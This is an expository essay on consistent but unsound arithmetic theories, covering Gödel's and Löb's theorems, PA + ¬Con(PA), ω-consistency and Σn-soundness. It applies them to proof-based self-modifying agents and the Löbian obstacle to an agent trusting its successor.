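# Consistent but unsound theories, and agents whose promised actions happen only at nonstandard times

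## Proof, truth and agents that act on proofs

A formal theory is consistent if no contradiction follows from its axioms, and a theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories prove falsehoods. This difference matters for some designs of artificial agents that act only on proofs. In one example, there is an endless line of such agents, one for each day, whose shared goal is that somebody press a certain button, no matter when. The first agent proves that a later one will press the button, so it leaves the button alone. Every later agent does the same, so nobody ever presses it. Each agent has proved something false, but the theories they reason with can still be consistent.

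### Peano arithmetic and proofs as numbers

The standard theory of the counting numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, successor ("the next number after"), addition, multiplication and equality, along with the usual logical vocabulary, including "for every number" and "for some number". A handful of axioms fix the basic behaviour of these symbols: zero is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, and so on. All the other axioms are instances of induction. For each formula φ(x) of the language, PA has the axiom that if φ holds of 0, and holds of a number's successor whenever it holds of the number, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, one per formula, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's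 *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes.

Checking proofs is mechanical too. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the list line by line. Smith (2011), in *Gödel Without (Too Many) Tears*, warns against confusing this with deciding whether a sentence has a proof. No general method can decide that for theories with even a modest amount of arithmetic.

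Kurt Gödel's idea was to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. In an example from the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the symbol "0" has code 1 and the symbol "=" has code 5. The string "0 = 0" therefore has the codes 1, 5, 1. Using these as exponents of the first three primes gives the string's number, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every string gets its own number this way, and factoring the number recovers the string. A proof is a list of strings, so it gets a number in the same way, with the numbers of its sentences as exponents.

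Because a machine can check proofs, the language of arithmetic contains a formula that holds of x and y exactly when x encodes a proof, in a given theory T, of the sentence with number y. Adding "for some number x" to the front of this formula gives the provability predicate of T. Prov_T(A) stands for the arithmetical sentence that some number encodes a proof of A in T. The consistency sentence, Con(T), is "no number encodes a proof in T of 0 = 1". Written out in full, it is a very long statement about sums and products, but for any theory T that contains PA, it is true exactly when T is consistent.

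### Two standards for a theory

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and PA proves that 0 is not 1, so a theory that contains PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. Consistency depends only on which strings of symbols follow from which, so one can study it without asking what the symbols mean. Soundness does depend on their meaning, because a theory is sound if all its theorems are true in the standard model, which consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... under ordinary addition and multiplication.

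A consistent theory can be unsound. For example, the theory whose only axiom is "every number equals 0" is consistent, because the axiom holds in a structure with a single object and no contradiction holds in any structure. But the theory is unsound, because the axiom is false of the counting numbers.

The example is trivial because PA proves that 1 is not 0, so adding PA's axioms makes the theory inconsistent. If a consistent theory contains all of PA and has false theorems, they must be ones that PA cannot refute. Whether PA can refute a false sentence depends a good deal on the sentence's logical form.

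### Statements about programs

Logicians sort arithmetical statements by their unbounded quantifiers, the phrases "for every number" and "for some number" that range over all numbers. A bounded quantifier, such as "for every number up to 100", does not count, since it can be checked in finitely many steps. Computer programs make good examples because a single number can encode a program's whole finished run, just as it can encode a proof. Let p be a program.

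| Class | Unbounded quantifiers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ0 | none | p halts within 100 steps |
| Σ1 | some number ... | p halts (some number encodes a finished run of p) |
| Π1 | every number ... | p never halts (every number fails to encode a finished run of p) |
| Σ2 | some ... every ... | on some input, p runs forever |
| Π2 | every ... some ... | p halts on every input |

Negation swaps the Σ and Π classes of the same level. Prov_T(A) is Σ1 because it amounts to the claim that a program searching through all proofs in T for a proof of A eventually halts. Con(T) is Π1 because it amounts to the claim that the search for a proof of 0 = 1 never halts. If the agents in the line are programs in a computable world, "some agent presses the button" is also Σ1.

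PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. Suppose p really halts. Then some ordinary number n encodes its finished run, and "n encodes a finished run of p" is a Δ0 statement about a particular number. PA can settle every such statement by calculation. Its axioms for addition and multiplication are enough to compute any sum or product of particular numbers. PA also proves that any number up to n is 0, or 1, or 2, and so on up to n, so "for every x up to n" becomes a finite string of "and"s, and "for some x up to n" a finite string of "or"s. This leaves finitely many equations and inequalities between particular numbers, and PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones. Once PA has proved that n encodes a finished run of p, it follows in one logical step that some number does. The argument doesn't use induction, so a much weaker theory would do.

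Nothing similar works for Π1 sentences. If p never halts, then no number encodes a finished run of p. PA proves this for each particular number, but there are infinitely many numbers, and a finite proof cannot list them all. PA can sometimes prove the general statement by induction, but not for every p that never halts.

PA does at least refute every false Π1 sentence. If a theory contains PA and proves "p never halts" when p in fact halts, then it also proves "p halts", by the argument just given, and is inconsistent. So a consistent theory that contains PA is never wrong when it proves a Π1 sentence, however badly it errs elsewhere. Σ1 theorems have no such protection. Suppose that p runs forever and that T proves "p halts". To reach a contradiction one would need a proof in T of "p never halts", and the truth of that sentence does not guarantee it a proof. A theory can therefore be consistent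 and wrong about whether a program halts, or about whether anybody presses a button. (Σ1-soundness, a weaker condition than full soundness, rules out exactly this kind of error.)

### Four theorems

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*, the completeness theorem was the main result of Gödel's 1929 dissertation. One form of the theorem is that a theory is consistent exactly when it has a model, meaning a collection of objects, with an interpretation of the theory's symbols, in which all its axioms hold. A theory with a model must be consistent because a contradiction can't hold in any model. The converse, that every consistent theory has a model, is more surprising. The model need not be the ordinary counting numbers. Suppose a consistent theory proves "p halts" for a program p that runs forever. Each of the theory's models must then contain an object that plays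 the part of the finished run. No ordinary number can do this, so the object is a "nonstandard" number, larger than all the ordinary ones.

According to the completeness theorem, logic is complete in the sense that whatever follows from given axioms can be proved from them. "Complete" has a different meaning in Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern particular theories in which some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted.

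They rest on the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x), one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that the theory proves "D if and only if A holds of the number of D". *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains the construction with an English counterpart. A predicate's diagonalization is the sentence formed by applying the predicate to its own quotation, as in "'is English' is English". The diagonalization of "has a diagonalization that is not provable" is therefore a sentence about that predicate's diagonalization, which is the sentence itself. People often describe such sentences as being about themselves, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma shows only that D and the statement about D's number provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

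Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent theory T does not prove Con(T), provided that T contains enough arithmetic (PA is more than enough) and that a machine can recognise its axioms. In outline, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which T proves "G if and only if not Prov_T(G)". Suppose T proved G. Then Prov_T(G) would be a true Σ1 sentence, so T would prove it, and would therefore also prove the negation of G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. This reasoning can be formalised in T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T does not do. The theorem only limits what T itself proves, so a stronger theory may well prove Con(T), and people may have excellent grounds for believing it.

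Löb's theorem generalises this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what one can say about sentences that are provably equivalent to their own provability, and Martin Löb answered three years later with a broader result:

If T proves "Prov_T(A) → A", then T already proves A.

Everything PA proves is true, so every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A" is true. But PA proves such a sentence only when it also proves A. For example, if a program p never halts but PA does not prove this, then PA also does not prove "if PA proves that p never halts, then p never halts".

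*A Proof of Löb's Theorem using Computability Theory* takes the quickest route to Löb's theorem, which is to derive it from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "Prov_PA(A) → A". Add the negation of A to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that PA does not prove A. But PA fails to prove A exactly when PA plus not-A is consistent, since deriving a contradiction from not-A proves A. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves A. Conversely, taking A to be 0 = 1 in Löb's theorem gives the second incompleteness theorem.

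### An agent that acts on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with two parts. The first, the suggester, is clever but not fully trusted. It receives the agent's observation and proposes an action, together with a formal proof in some theory T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a default "fallback" action. The second part checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. If the proof is invalid or the suggester returns nothing, the agent takes the fallback, which might be to do nothing. The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it finds a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares work with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and its extensions. These theories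 include arithmetic, so the theorems above apply to them.

They concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but argue that it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, which an agent has to do when it considers future versions of itself. They also expect similar trouble in systems without formal proofs, and mention a scheme by Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities and leads to nearly the same paradox.

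The designer of such an agent can justify trusting it by arguing that its expected utility is never lower than that of its fallback action. The agent either takes the fallback or does something that T proves is at least as good, and whatever T proves is true. The last premise assumes that T is sound, which in general does not follow from T's consistency alone.

Trouble starts when the agent has to make the same argument about another agent. Suppose the proposed action is to build a successor of the same design (or for the agent to rewrite itself into one), with its own suggester, its own fallback and a theory T′. The suggester now has to prove in T that this is at least as good as the current fallback. The expected utility of building the successor is an average over the observations it might make, weighted by their probabilities, of the expected utility of what it then does, plus a term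 for the chance that it never gets to run as designed. Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves this much. They also assume that T proves that a successor which always took its own fallback action would be good enough. So the remaining task is to show in T that, whatever the successor observes, its action is at least as good as its fallback. The proof goes like this:

1. The successor's source code shows that, on any observation, it either takes its fallback action or takes an action for which it has found a proof in T′ of "this action is at least as good as the fallback".
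2. In the first case there is nothing to show.
3. In the second case, "T′ proves that this action is at least as good" has to lead to "this action is at least as good".

The third step does not follow from the source code. If the agent had the successor's proof in hand, it could check the proof and, where the two theories agree, repeat it. But the point of having a successor is to leave some decisions until later, on the strength of proofs that nobody has found yet. So the step has to hold in general, for whatever the successor might prove. For every formula φ(n), T must prove:

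for every number n, Prov_T′(φ(n)) → φ(n)

This is the trust schema, which has one statement for each formula because no single formula of arithmetic defines truth for all the others. With it, the agent can complete the third step and justify building its successor.

If T and T′ were the same theory, an agent could keep its standards of proof when it rewrites itself, but T would be inconsistent. Such a theory can be written down, since the diagonal lemma allows axioms that refer to provability from those same axioms. When φ is 0 = 1, the schema becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to Con(T). T then proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Löb's theorem gives a more specific result, because it applies to each formula in the schema separately. If φ is "this action is at least as good as the fallback", the trust schema for φ alone lets T prove φ of every action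 on every observation. Fallenstein and Soares remark that this would make the fallback the worst of all possible policies. The proof check would also be useless, since every action would have a valid proof.

If T and T′ are both plain ZFC, without the schema, no contradiction arises as long as ZFC is consistent, as nearly everyone believes. But the argument stops at the third step, so the agent cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite that leaves most of its design intact. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, following earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

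Löb's theorem rules out the trust schema only when a theory applies it to itself. Let T be PA together with the trust schema for PA. PA is sound, so the new axioms are true and T is sound too. An agent that reasons in T can justify building a successor that reasons in PA. But that successor has no trust schema for PA, so it cannot use this argument to justify building another agent like itself.

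## How a consistent theory can assert that it is inconsistent

Adding the trust schema for PA to PA gives a theory that proves Con(PA). We can also extend PA in the opposite direction. Let S be PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), which is the sentence "some number encodes a proof in PA of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, so S is unsound, but S is still consistent.

To see why, suppose that S proves 0 = 1. Then PA proves "if ¬Con(PA), then 0 = 1". PA also proves that 0 is not 1, so it proves Con(PA). By the second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, S is too. PA can formalise this argument. It can also prove the converse, that if S is consistent then so is PA, because S contains all of PA's axioms. PA therefore proves that S is consistent if and only if PA is.

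This argument assumes only that PA is consistent, which doesn't rule out that PA already proves ¬Con(PA), in which case S would have the same theorems as PA. Koskensilta (2006) points out in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements* that the second incompleteness theorem only stops a consistent theory from proving that it is consistent. If the theory proves false Σ1 sentences, it may well prove, wrongly, that it is inconsistent. PA does not do this, because its theorems are true, but S does.

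### What S proves

S proves that PA is inconsistent, since that is its extra axiom. It also proves its own inconsistency. Yan Sheng gives the steps in *A Theory That Proves Its Own Inconsistency*. Every proof in PA is also a proof in S, because S has all of PA's axioms, and PA can prove this. So PA, and therefore S, proves "if PA proves 0 = 1, then S proves 0 = 1". The "if" part is an axiom of S, so S proves ¬Con(S).

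S also proves Prov_PA(A) for every sentence A. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a simple calculation turns any number that encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1 into one that encodes a PA proof of A, and PA proves that the calculation works. So S proves both "PA proves that every number is even" and "PA proves that some number is odd". For any action an agent might take, S also proves that PA proves the action is better than the fallback.

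### Why S does not prove 0 = 1

It may seem that a theory with such theorems must also prove 0 = 1. One way to get there would be to copy out the PA proof of 0 = 1, since every PA proof is also an S proof. But S proves only that some number encodes such a proof, without supplying the number. In fact, for each particular number n, S proves by calculation that n does not encode one. So S proves that 0 doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1, that 1 doesn't, that 2 doesn't and so on, and it also proves that some number does. A theory with this combination of theorems is ω-inconsistent. It need not be inconsistent in the ordinary sense, because an ordinary proof has finitely many lines and so can't draw on all of these theorems at once. (In a model of S, a nonstandard number plays the part of the proof.)

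Another way would be to infer 0 = 1 directly from "PA proves 0 = 1". This inference needs the instance of the trust schema for PA that amounts to Con(PA), which S refutes. More generally, since S proves Prov_PA(A) for every A, the sentence "if PA proves A, then A" is equivalent in S to A itself. Adding the whole trust schema for PA to S would therefore amount to adding every sentence as an axiom. For the same reason, Löb's theorem is trivial for S. If S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S proves A, because it already proves "S proves A".

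S does allow a weaker kind of trust. For each particular number n, PA, and therefore S, proves "if n encodes a PA proof of A, then A". If n encodes such a proof, PA proves A and hence the conditional. If it doesn't, PA proves by calculation that it doesn't, and the conditional follows. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, calls this principle explicit reflection and traces it to a suggestion Gödel made in 1938. It lets an agent that reasons in S use any PA proof it has, but doesn't let it infer A from a theorem that a proof of A exists, or rely on proofs that a successor has yet to find.

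### The Gödel sentence of S

The Gödel sentence of S is a sentence G for which S proves "G if and only if S does not prove G". S proves that every sentence has a proof in S, so it proves that G has one, and therefore it refutes G. But G is true, because it is equivalent to the statement that S does not prove G, and a consistent theory does not prove its own Gödel sentence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Gödel's first incompleteness theorem with a different condition for each half. A consistent theory does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and if the theory is also Σ1-sound, it does not refute G. S is consistent but not Σ1-sound, because it proves the false Σ1 sentence "some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1", so the second half does not apply to it. The theorem is often summarised without the Σ1-soundness condition, and S is a counterexample to that version.

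S refutes Con(S), so showing that S leaves some sentence undecided requires a different sentence. Heck (2013), in *Is PA + ~Con(PA) a complete theory?*, and van Oosten (2013), in the same mailing-list discussion, point to one that J. Barkley Rosser devised in 1936, which a theory leaves undecided as long as it is consistent. Scott Aaronson's *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines* paraphrases it as "For every proof of this sentence in F, there's a shorter disproof", where F is the theory.

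Take F to be S, and suppose that S proved its Rosser sentence. Then S would also prove that a shorter disproof exists. Only finitely many strings are shorter than the proof, so S can prove whether each one is a disproof. If one of them is, S has proved both the sentence and its negation. If none is, S proves that no shorter disproof exists, which contradicts what it proved before. A similar finite check shows that a consistent S does not refute the sentence either. S does prove that the sentence has both a proof and a disproof, but it does not prove which is shorter.

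### A program that searches for a contradiction

A program illustrates this. At each step n, it checks whether n encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and halts if it does. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever. The sentence "the program halts" is ¬Con(PA), so S proves it. For each particular n, S also proves that the program has not halted by step n.

Suppose an observer who reasons in S watches the program run. After a million steps, or a billion, the program hasn't halted, but S already proved that it wouldn't have halted by then, so the observer has no reason to be surprised. S proves that the program will halt but doesn't prove any specific limit on the number of steps, so no finite series of observations can refute the theorem. By contrast, a theory that contained PA and proved "the program halts within a billion steps" would be inconsistent, because PA refutes that sentence by calculation.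 Aaronson, who calls theories like S "self-hating", likewise notes that no amount of looking could rule out the false theorem.

The observer can know without watching the program that it won't halt for a very long time. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) cites a result by Pudlák that, for each n, PA can prove that no PA proof of a contradiction is shorter than n symbols. The shortest proof of this grows at most polynomially with n. The number of strings to check grows exponentially, so for large n the proof is far shorter than a record of the search. The observer could use such proofs to rule out halting within some enormous number of steps, and would still expect the program to halt after that.

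The mistake may do the observer no harm. The observer would accept any odds on a bet that the program will eventually halt, and if the bet had no time limit, would never have to pay. But if the observer puts off a job until the program halts, the job never gets done.

### Whether S is incoherent

S may seem incoherent, like a person who says "my beliefs contradict each other, and I stand by all of them". Someone who believes every theorem of S must believe that S proves 0 = 1. They also believe that 0 is not 1, so they must conclude that S has a false theorem.

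This is a good reason not to believe S, but it doesn't produce a contradiction in S. The argument depends on the general claim that every theorem of S is true, which can't be stated in arithmetic because arithmetic has no truth formula. S includes each axiom of PA, but it has no sentence stating that all of them are true. With such a sentence, and induction for formulas about truth, one could prove that every line of every PA proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it would follow that PA is consistent, which contradicts the extra axiom.

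For each finite set of PA's axioms that anyone could write down, PA proves that the set is consistent, a theorem that Artemov credits to Mostowski. S therefore proves this too. But S also proves that PA as a whole is inconsistent, and that any contradiction in PA must come from some finite set of its axioms. So, as with the numbers, S proves that some finite set of PA's axioms leads to a contradiction, even though it proves the consistency of each one that anyone could write down.

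A more direct reply to the charge of incoherence is that PA can interpret S. This means that some translation from the language of S into the language of PA turns every theorem of S into a theorem of PA. A contradiction in S would therefore become a contradiction in PA, which gives another proof that S is consistent if PA is. The translation need not preserve meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a simple theory of ancestors, which can be interpreted in arithmetic even though ancestors are not numbers. Similarly, the translation of "number" in S need not mean an ordinary number.

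*Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) derives this from another result, which is that every Π1 theorem of S is already a theorem of PA. Suppose S proves a Π1 sentence π, so that PA proves "if ¬Con(PA), then π". The next steps take place inside PA:

1. Assume that PA proves π, and suppose for contradiction that π is false.
2. The negation of π is then a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it.
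3. PA therefore proves both π and its negation, so ¬Con(PA) holds.
4. But if ¬Con(PA) holds, so does π, which contradicts the supposition that π is false.

This shows that PA proves "if PA proves π, then π", so by Löb's theorem, PA proves π. So the extra axiom never helps S prove that a program runs forever.

### What it takes to call ¬Con(PA) false

S is unsound whether or not PA is consistent, because if PA is consistent, the extra axiom is false, and if PA is inconsistent, S proves everything, including 0 = 1. But we must assume that PA is consistent to say that the extra axiom is false or that S is consistent.

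Chow sets out the grounds for this assumption. The usual proof is that the counting numbers are a model of PA. This proof is easy to formalise in set theory, and much weaker axioms would do. But it requires accepting that every formula of arithmetic expresses a definite property of the numbers, however many alternating "for every" and "for some" quantifiers it has. Gerhard Gentzen's proof from the 1930s does not require this. It uses a weak theory that makes no reference to infinite sets, plus one principle about certain nested finite lists. The principle is that if a mechanical procedure produces a sequence of such lists in which no list is larger than the one before, the sequence eventually stops changing.

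Some distinguished mathematicians have still doubted that PA is consistent. In a 2010 lecture Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said he suspected that someone might one day find an inconsistency in it. About a year later Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that even a small fragment of a much weaker theory was inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error, and Nelson withdrew the claim. Chow concludes that the consistency of PA is a proven theorem by the usual standards of mathematics. Anyone who applies stricter standards has to give up a good deal of ordinary mathematics too. For example, a strict formalist who denies that any theorem gives information about strings of symbols cannot use the irrationality of √2 to conclude that a computer search for positive whole numbers with a² = 2b² will never succeed.

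Artemov accepts that PA is consistent but objects to using Con(PA) to express this. In a nonstandard model, "every number" in Con(PA) includes nonstandard numbers, which do not encode real proofs. Artemov therefore regards Con(PA) as a stronger claim than consistency. On this view, the consistency of PA is the series of statements "0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. PA proves each statement, and Artemov describes a single procedure that generates the proofs and shows that PA can verify this procedure. Artemov argues that PA proves its own consistency in this sense, and that nothing in logic stops formal systems, including AI systems, from verifying themselves.

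The mathematics is correct, but the problem with S remains. Artemov's procedure also works for S, because S can prove the facts the procedure requires about the one extra axiom. So S proves its own consistency in Artemov's sense and still proves that the search program halts, which is the error that keeps the observer waiting. This kind of self-verification doesn't supply the trust schema either, because it covers proofs one at a time.

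Artemov's objection shows that calling ¬Con(PA) false also assumes that "some number" means some ordinary number. That is the natural reading when the sentence is about a program that somebody is watching, because the observer can only wait for steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on.

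## The grades of reliability between consistency and soundness

The theory S is consistent but wrong about whether a particular program halts. Other consistent theories are never wrong about halting, and their only false theorems are more complicated statements. Logicians grade consistent theories by the kinds of statement on which they are reliable.

A theory is Σn-sound if every Σn sentence it proves is true, and Πn-sound if every Πn sentence it proves is true. The classes continue the earlier pattern, so a Σ3 sentence has the form "some ... every ... some ..." and a Π3 sentence the form "every ... some ... every ...". Each class includes all the classes at lower levels, because adding a quantifier over an unused variable doesn't change what a sentence means. A theory of arithmetic that is Σn-sound for every n is sound.

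### Soundness one class at a time

Every consistent extension of PA is Π1-sound, because PA refutes every false Π1 sentence.

Every Σ1-sound theory is also Π2-sound. Suppose such a theory proves "for every x, σ(x)", where σ(x) is a Σ1 formula. Then it also proves σ(0), σ(1), σ(2) and so on. These are Σ1 sentences, so they are all true, and σ(x) therefore holds for every number. For example, if a Σ1-sound theory proves that a program halts on every input, then the program does halt on every input.

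The same argument shows that Σn-soundness implies Π(n+1)-soundness for any n. This has a formal counterpart in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019), which notes that, over a weak base theory, the trust schema for Σn formulas is equivalent to the trust schema for Π(n+1) formulas.

Σn-soundness does not imply Σ(n+1)-soundness. Salehi (2022) constructs a counterexample at every level in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*. The construction uses the fact that a theory is Σm-sound exactly when it is consistent with the set of all true Πm sentences. If the theory proves a false Σm sentence, the negation is a true Πm sentence that contradicts the theory. Conversely, if the set of true Πm sentences contradicts the theory, then finitely many of them do. The theory therefore proves that at least one of these is false, and that statement is equivalent to a false Σm sentence.

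A generalisation of Gödel's theorem gives a true Π(m+1) sentence, "for every x, σ(x)", that does not follow from PA even with every true Πm sentence as an extra axiom. Salehi's theory consists of PA, the axioms σ(0), σ(1), σ(2) and so on, and the false axiom "some number lacks σ". Each σ(n) is a true Σm sentence, so it follows from a true sentence about a particular number, and that sentence is at most Πm. The whole theory is therefore consistent with all the true Πm sentences, which makes it Σm-sound, although its last axiom is a false Σ(m+1) sentence. Like S, it is ω-inconsistent, because it proves σ(n) for each particular number n and also that some number lacks σ.

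### Gödel's assumption and Rosser's improvement

A theory is ω-consistent if there is no property P for which it proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, and also proves "some number lacks P". Gödel introduced this condition in 1931 to prove the second half of his first incompleteness theorem, that a theory F does not refute its Gödel sentence G. Suppose that a consistent F does refute G. Then F proves that some number encodes a proof of G. But since F is consistent, G has no proof in F, and F proves of each particular number that it does not encode one. Consistency alone does not rule this out, so Gödel assumed ω-consistency, which does.

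In the informal introduction to his paper, Gödel makes a simpler assumption, that every provable formula is true. He wrote that the full proof would replace it with a "purely formal and much weaker one". Salehi observes that Gödel explains in detail why ω-consistency is stronger than consistency but never explains why it is much weaker than soundness. Salehi suggests a possible reason, which is that arithmetic can express a theory's ω-consistency but cannot define truth, as Gödel already knew.

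The difference between the two assumptions also affects another passage in the introduction, where Gödel argues that G is true because it says that it is unprovable, and it is. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, show that this form of argument can fail for an unsound theory. Let T be a consistent theory with a false theorem φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ for which PA proves "ψ if and only if (φ if and only if T does not prove ψ)". Since T proves φ, it also proves "ψ if and only if T does not prove ψ", which is the usual sense in which a sentence says that it is unprovable. By Gödel's argument, T does not prove ψ. But since φ is false, ψ is true only if T proves it, so ψ is false. The problem does not arise for G because PA proves that G is equivalent to its own unprovability, so the equivalence is true.

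Σ1-soundness, which is weaker than ω-consistency, is enough for Gödel's theorem, because "some number encodes a proof of G" is a Σ1 sentence. An even weaker condition also suffices. As Salehi recalls, Gödel noted on the last page of his paper that the theory need only be consistent with its own consistency sentence, which means that it does not prove its own inconsistency. S does not meet this condition, but some theories meet it without being Σ1-sound.

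For example, let W be PA plus the axiom "PA proves ¬Con(PA)", which is a false Σ1 sentence. W does not prove its own inconsistency. The theory PA + Con(PA) is consistent, so by the second incompleteness theorem it stays consistent if we add the false claim that it is inconsistent. That claim is equivalent to W's axiom, so the enlarged theory contains W. It also proves Con(W). If W were inconsistent, PA would refute W's axiom, and so would prove that there is something PA does not prove. PA would then prove its own consistency and therefore be inconsistent, which Con(PA) rules out. So W is consistent with Con(W).

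Rosser's 1936 sentence needs no assumption beyond consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosser replaced "some number encodes a proof of A" with "some number encodes a proof of A, and no smaller number encodes a proof of the negation of A". In a consistent theory, the same sentences satisfy both conditions, but applying the diagonal lemma to the negation of Rosser's condition gives the Rosser sentence instead of G.

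Rosser's condition can't be used to prove the second incompleteness theorem, because a theory can prove its own consistency in Rosser's sense. Let m be a number that encodes a proof of "0 is not 1". No number above m can satisfy Rosser's condition for the sentence 0 = 1, because the smaller number m encodes a proof of its negation. The theory can rule out the numbers up to m one by one.

### What ω-consistency guarantees

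ω-consistency guarantees the truth of several kinds of theorem, so the notion may still be worth having even though Rosser's proof does not need it. Salehi quotes the logician Craig Smoryński as finding it "pointless".

ω-consistency implies Σ1-soundness. Suppose T proves a false Σ1 sentence, "some x has δ(x)", where δ(x) is a Δ0 formula. Since the sentence is false, δ(0), δ(1), δ(2) and so on are all false, and PA refutes each of them by calculation. T therefore proves that some number has δ and also proves of each particular number that it does not, so it is ω-inconsistent.

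ω-consistency also implies Σ2-soundness, by almost the same argument. Suppose T proves a false Σ2 sentence, "some x has π(x)", where π(x) is a Π1 formula. Every π(n) is then a false Π1 sentence, and PA refutes all of those too, so T is again ω-inconsistent. Π3-soundness follows, because Σn-soundness always gives Π(n+1)-soundness.

The argument fails for Σ3 sentences. If "some x has π(x)" is false and π(x) is a Π2 formula, then every π(n) is false, and its negation is a true Σ2 sentence, which PA need not prove.

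Kreisel divided ω-consistency into grades. *Doubly partially conservative sentences* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) defines a theory as n-consistent if there is no Σn formula P(x) for which the theory proves "some number has P" and also refutes P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. For n = 1 and n = 2, a theory is n-consistent exactly when it is Σn-sound. For n ≥ 3, n-consistency does not imply Σn-soundness, because some ω-consistent theories prove a false Σ3 sentence.

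Kreisel published the first example in 1955. Salehi's version of the proof takes four steps:

1. If T is ω-consistent, then for any sentence A, either T + A or T + ¬A is ω-consistent. Otherwise there are formulas P and Q such that T + A proves every P(n) but also that some number lacks P, and T + ¬A does the same for Q. Then T alone proves "if A then P(n), and if not A then Q(n)" for every n, but also that this fails for some number.
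2. If A is a true Σ3 sentence, T + ¬A is ω-inconsistent. A has the form "for some x, for every y, θ(x, y)", where θ is Σ1. Since A is true, there is a number k for which θ(k, 0), θ(k, 1) and so on are all true, and PA proves each of them. But ¬A implies that θ(k, y) fails for some y.
3. It follows that adding a true Σ3 sentence to an ω-consistent theory leaves it ω-consistent.
4. The statement "PA + κ is ω-inconsistent" is Σ3, so the diagonal lemma gives a Σ3 sentence κ that PA proves equivalent to it. If κ were true, PA + κ would be ω-consistent by step 3, and κ would be false. So κ is false, and this means that PA + κ is ω-consistent.

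Let ω-Con(PA) be the arithmetical sentence expressing that PA is ω-consistent. PA proves that κ is equivalent to ¬ω-Con(PA), so PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) is an ω-consistent theory whose extra axiom is a false Σ3 sentence. Rosser had already proved in 1937 that an ω-consistent theory stays ω-consistent when one adds the claim that the original theory is ω-inconsistent. This result is the counterpart for ω-consistency of the consistency of S.

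### ω-consistency and models

A theory is consistent exactly when it has a model, and a theory of arithmetic is sound exactly when the ordinary numbers are a model of it. ω-consistency lies between the two, and Salehi shows that no class of models characterizes it in this way.

The proof uses Daniel Isaacson's result that the set of all true arithmetical sentences is the only ω-consistent theory that settles every arithmetical sentence. Induction on the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy shows that an ω-consistent theory that settles every sentence proves all the true ones. Such a theory proves every true Δ0 sentence. If it proves all the truths of one level, then it proves each true "some" sentence of the next level from a true instance. For a true "every" sentence of the next level, it proves all the instances, so by ω-consistency it cannot refute the sentence, and since it settles every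 sentence, it must prove this one.

No class of models is such that a theory is ω-consistent exactly when it has a model in the class. If there were such a class, PA + κ would have a model in it. The set of all sentences that hold in this model would also be ω-consistent, and since it settles every sentence, it would contain only truths. But it would also contain κ, which is false.

The same result shows that an endless chain of ω-consistent theories, each extending the last, can have an ω-inconsistent union. One such chain starts with PA + κ and goes through all the arithmetical sentences in order, adding each sentence or its negation so as to preserve ω-consistency, which step 1 above always allows. The union settles every sentence and contains κ, so it is not ω-consistent. By contrast, the union of a chain of consistent theories is always consistent, because a proof of a contradiction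 has finitely many lines and would already exist in one of the theories.

### ω-consistency and the trust schema

Smoryński saw little point in ω-consistency, but he found that T is ω-consistent exactly when it remains consistent after adding both the trust schema for T and every true Π2 sentence.

The proof uses a third theory, T*, which is T plus every sentence "for every x, P(x)" for which T proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. T is ω-consistent exactly when T* is consistent. If T is ω-inconsistent, then T* contains a contradiction. Conversely, if T* is inconsistent, then finitely many of its new axioms contradict T. Joining these axioms with "and" gives a single property that T proves of each particular number. T also proves that some number lacks this property, so T is ω-inconsistent.

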